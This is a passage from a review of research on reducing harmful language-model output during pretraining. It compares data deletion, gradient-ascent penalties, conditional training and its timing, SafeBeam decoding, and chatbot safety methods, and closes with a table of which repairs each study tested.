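Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also compared deletion with a penalty in *IF-GUIDE*. They used influence estimates to rank the examples in a one-billion-token corpus by how much they contributed to toxic output, deleted the highest-ranked examples and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and LAMBADA accuracy by 13%.

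The researchers then kept all the text, applied gradient ascent to the 2% of tokens that seemed most responsible for toxicity, including the tokens directly beside them, and trained normally on the rest. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than ordinary ones, and less toxic than models whose training data had been filtered with a word list or a classifier. The researchers report that the models kept their fluency and their performance on other tasks.

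The penalty's apparent advantage may come partly from the selection method, which the researchers also changed. They scored whole examples when choosing what to delete, but single tokens when choosing what to penalize. They also subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, because words like "the" and punctuation marks had been getting high scores. Measuring the penalty's own contribution would require masking exactly the same tokens and comparing the results. The same classifier picked out the toxic reference texts for the influence estimates and measured the final toxicity.

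### Throughout pretraining or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer can wait until late in pretraining to use these methods. They took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and applied each method to the remaining tokens. Using the methods from the start worked better on all three tasks. For personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it covered the second half and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Under red teaming, the model with conditional training throughout took ten rounds of attack to leak as much as the late-trained model did after one.

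Developers with a finished model have reason to be careful with this result. The late runs had fewer graded tokens as well as a later start, so the experiment can't separate timing from quantity. Late conditional training also had to add two markers that the model had never seen. This made both behaviour and ability worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run.

A newer study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), used a larger model and varied when the interventions began. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used material from Maini and colleagues' earlier work: harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks, examples of refusals, and moral lessons. Some versions also had a special marker scattered through harmful text. The researchers introduced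 this material at the start of training, after 20% or after 60%, and the models saw only safe text until then. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated its replies. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. A delayed start was still better after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, the 20% start did best.

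The results changed when the researchers used the marker during generation, in a procedure called SafeBeam. It develops ten drafts in parallel and repeatedly discards those in which the marker is becoming likely. With SafeBeam, the model that had seen the marker from the beginning gave the safest replies to plain harmful requests. It had probably received the most training in connecting the marker with harmful text, and probes could separate harmful from harmless text most accurately using its internal numbers. Against automated attacks, however, SafeBeam worked better with the models that started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point didn't noticeably affect how well the models resisted these attacks.

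Starting early did not reduce the models' general ability:

| Start of the safety material | Average on seven benchmarks | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% of training | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The models that started early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, they refused a few more of these requests, but their answers were more helpful. Sam and colleagues attribute the benchmark scores to the quality of the rewritten text. The trivia scores could also reflect missing knowledge, since a model trained only on safe text doesn't learn whatever facts the harmful pages contained.

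These findings are compatible with the earlier result because the late-starting models in the two studies had seen different data. Korbak and colleagues' models had spent half or more of their training learning from bad text in the ordinary way, whereas Sam and colleagues' models had seen none of it before the safety material was introduced. A delay may therefore do little harm if the early data is clean. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments are consistent with this, since their models lost most of the benefit of filtering when the first 40% of training used unfiltered text.

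The timing study has the same problem with quantity, since an earlier start means more safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most material were not consistently the safest, so quantity can't explain everything. That is a fair point, but they appear to have measured the variation for ordinary sampling by repeating the sampling, not the pretraining, so the best starting point might differ in another training run.

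### No shared set of failures

In all these experiments, researchers score an entire corpus or filter every output, then report an average over thousands of prompts. A developer may instead need to fix one specific failure, such as a chatbot that insults people when they ask about superpowers. Conditional training might reduce average toxicity by a factor of thirteen without making that insult any less likely, and readers couldn't tell from the published averages.

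There seems to be no published study that runs all four repairs on one set of detected failures. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a Facebook study, comes closest. Crowdworkers provoked chatbots in 5,784 conversations and labeled the offensive replies. The researchers used most of the conversations to train a better harm classifier and held some back for testing. With a chatbot of 2.7 billion parameters, they compared a blocklist, filtered training data and control tokens, but not unlikelihood training. They also tested their own method, which replaced the reply to each offensive message in the training data with a change of subject. The chatbot trained this way was safer than existing chatbots and no less engaging. However, the provoked failures came from several chatbots, and the researchers used them to improve the classifier rather than to repair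 each failure and test related ones.

The next table shows which kinds of repair each study covered.

| Study | Blocking at the output | Data removal | Conditioning | Pushing down bad text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Word list | No (further training on clean text) | Control tokens | No |
| Xu, Ju and colleagues | Word list, classifier | Yes | Control tokens | No |
| Welbl and colleagues | Classifier | Yes | No | No |
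| Korbak and colleagues | No | Yes | Control tokens | Unlikelihood |
| Coalson and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Gradient ascent |

The conditioning column contains only labels that the model learned in training. None of the five studies tested the proposal by Perez and colleagues to put an example of good behaviour in the prompt of an already trained chatbot.

Measuring a repair separately on old failures and old successes can expose damage that an average over prompts may hide. *Measure Then Revise* (2026) describes attempts to repair an AI agent that handles customer service tasks for a shop. Rules written in response to its observed mistakes raised its success rate by only 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points on tasks it had previously failed, and lowered its accuracy by 26 points on tasks it had previously done correctly. Checks that stepped in just before the agent changed the database, which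 work somewhat like a blocklist, worsened results on the tasks they covered in 32 of 36 versions. These were errors of competence, and rules against insults might behave differently.

Cost is one likely reason nobody has done this for harmful text, since a fair test of data removal requires pretraining two models, one with the data removed and one with nothing removed. Without the second model, a developer could mistake chance for success, because some questions that once drew an insult would no longer do so after retraining even if the developer had deleted nothing.
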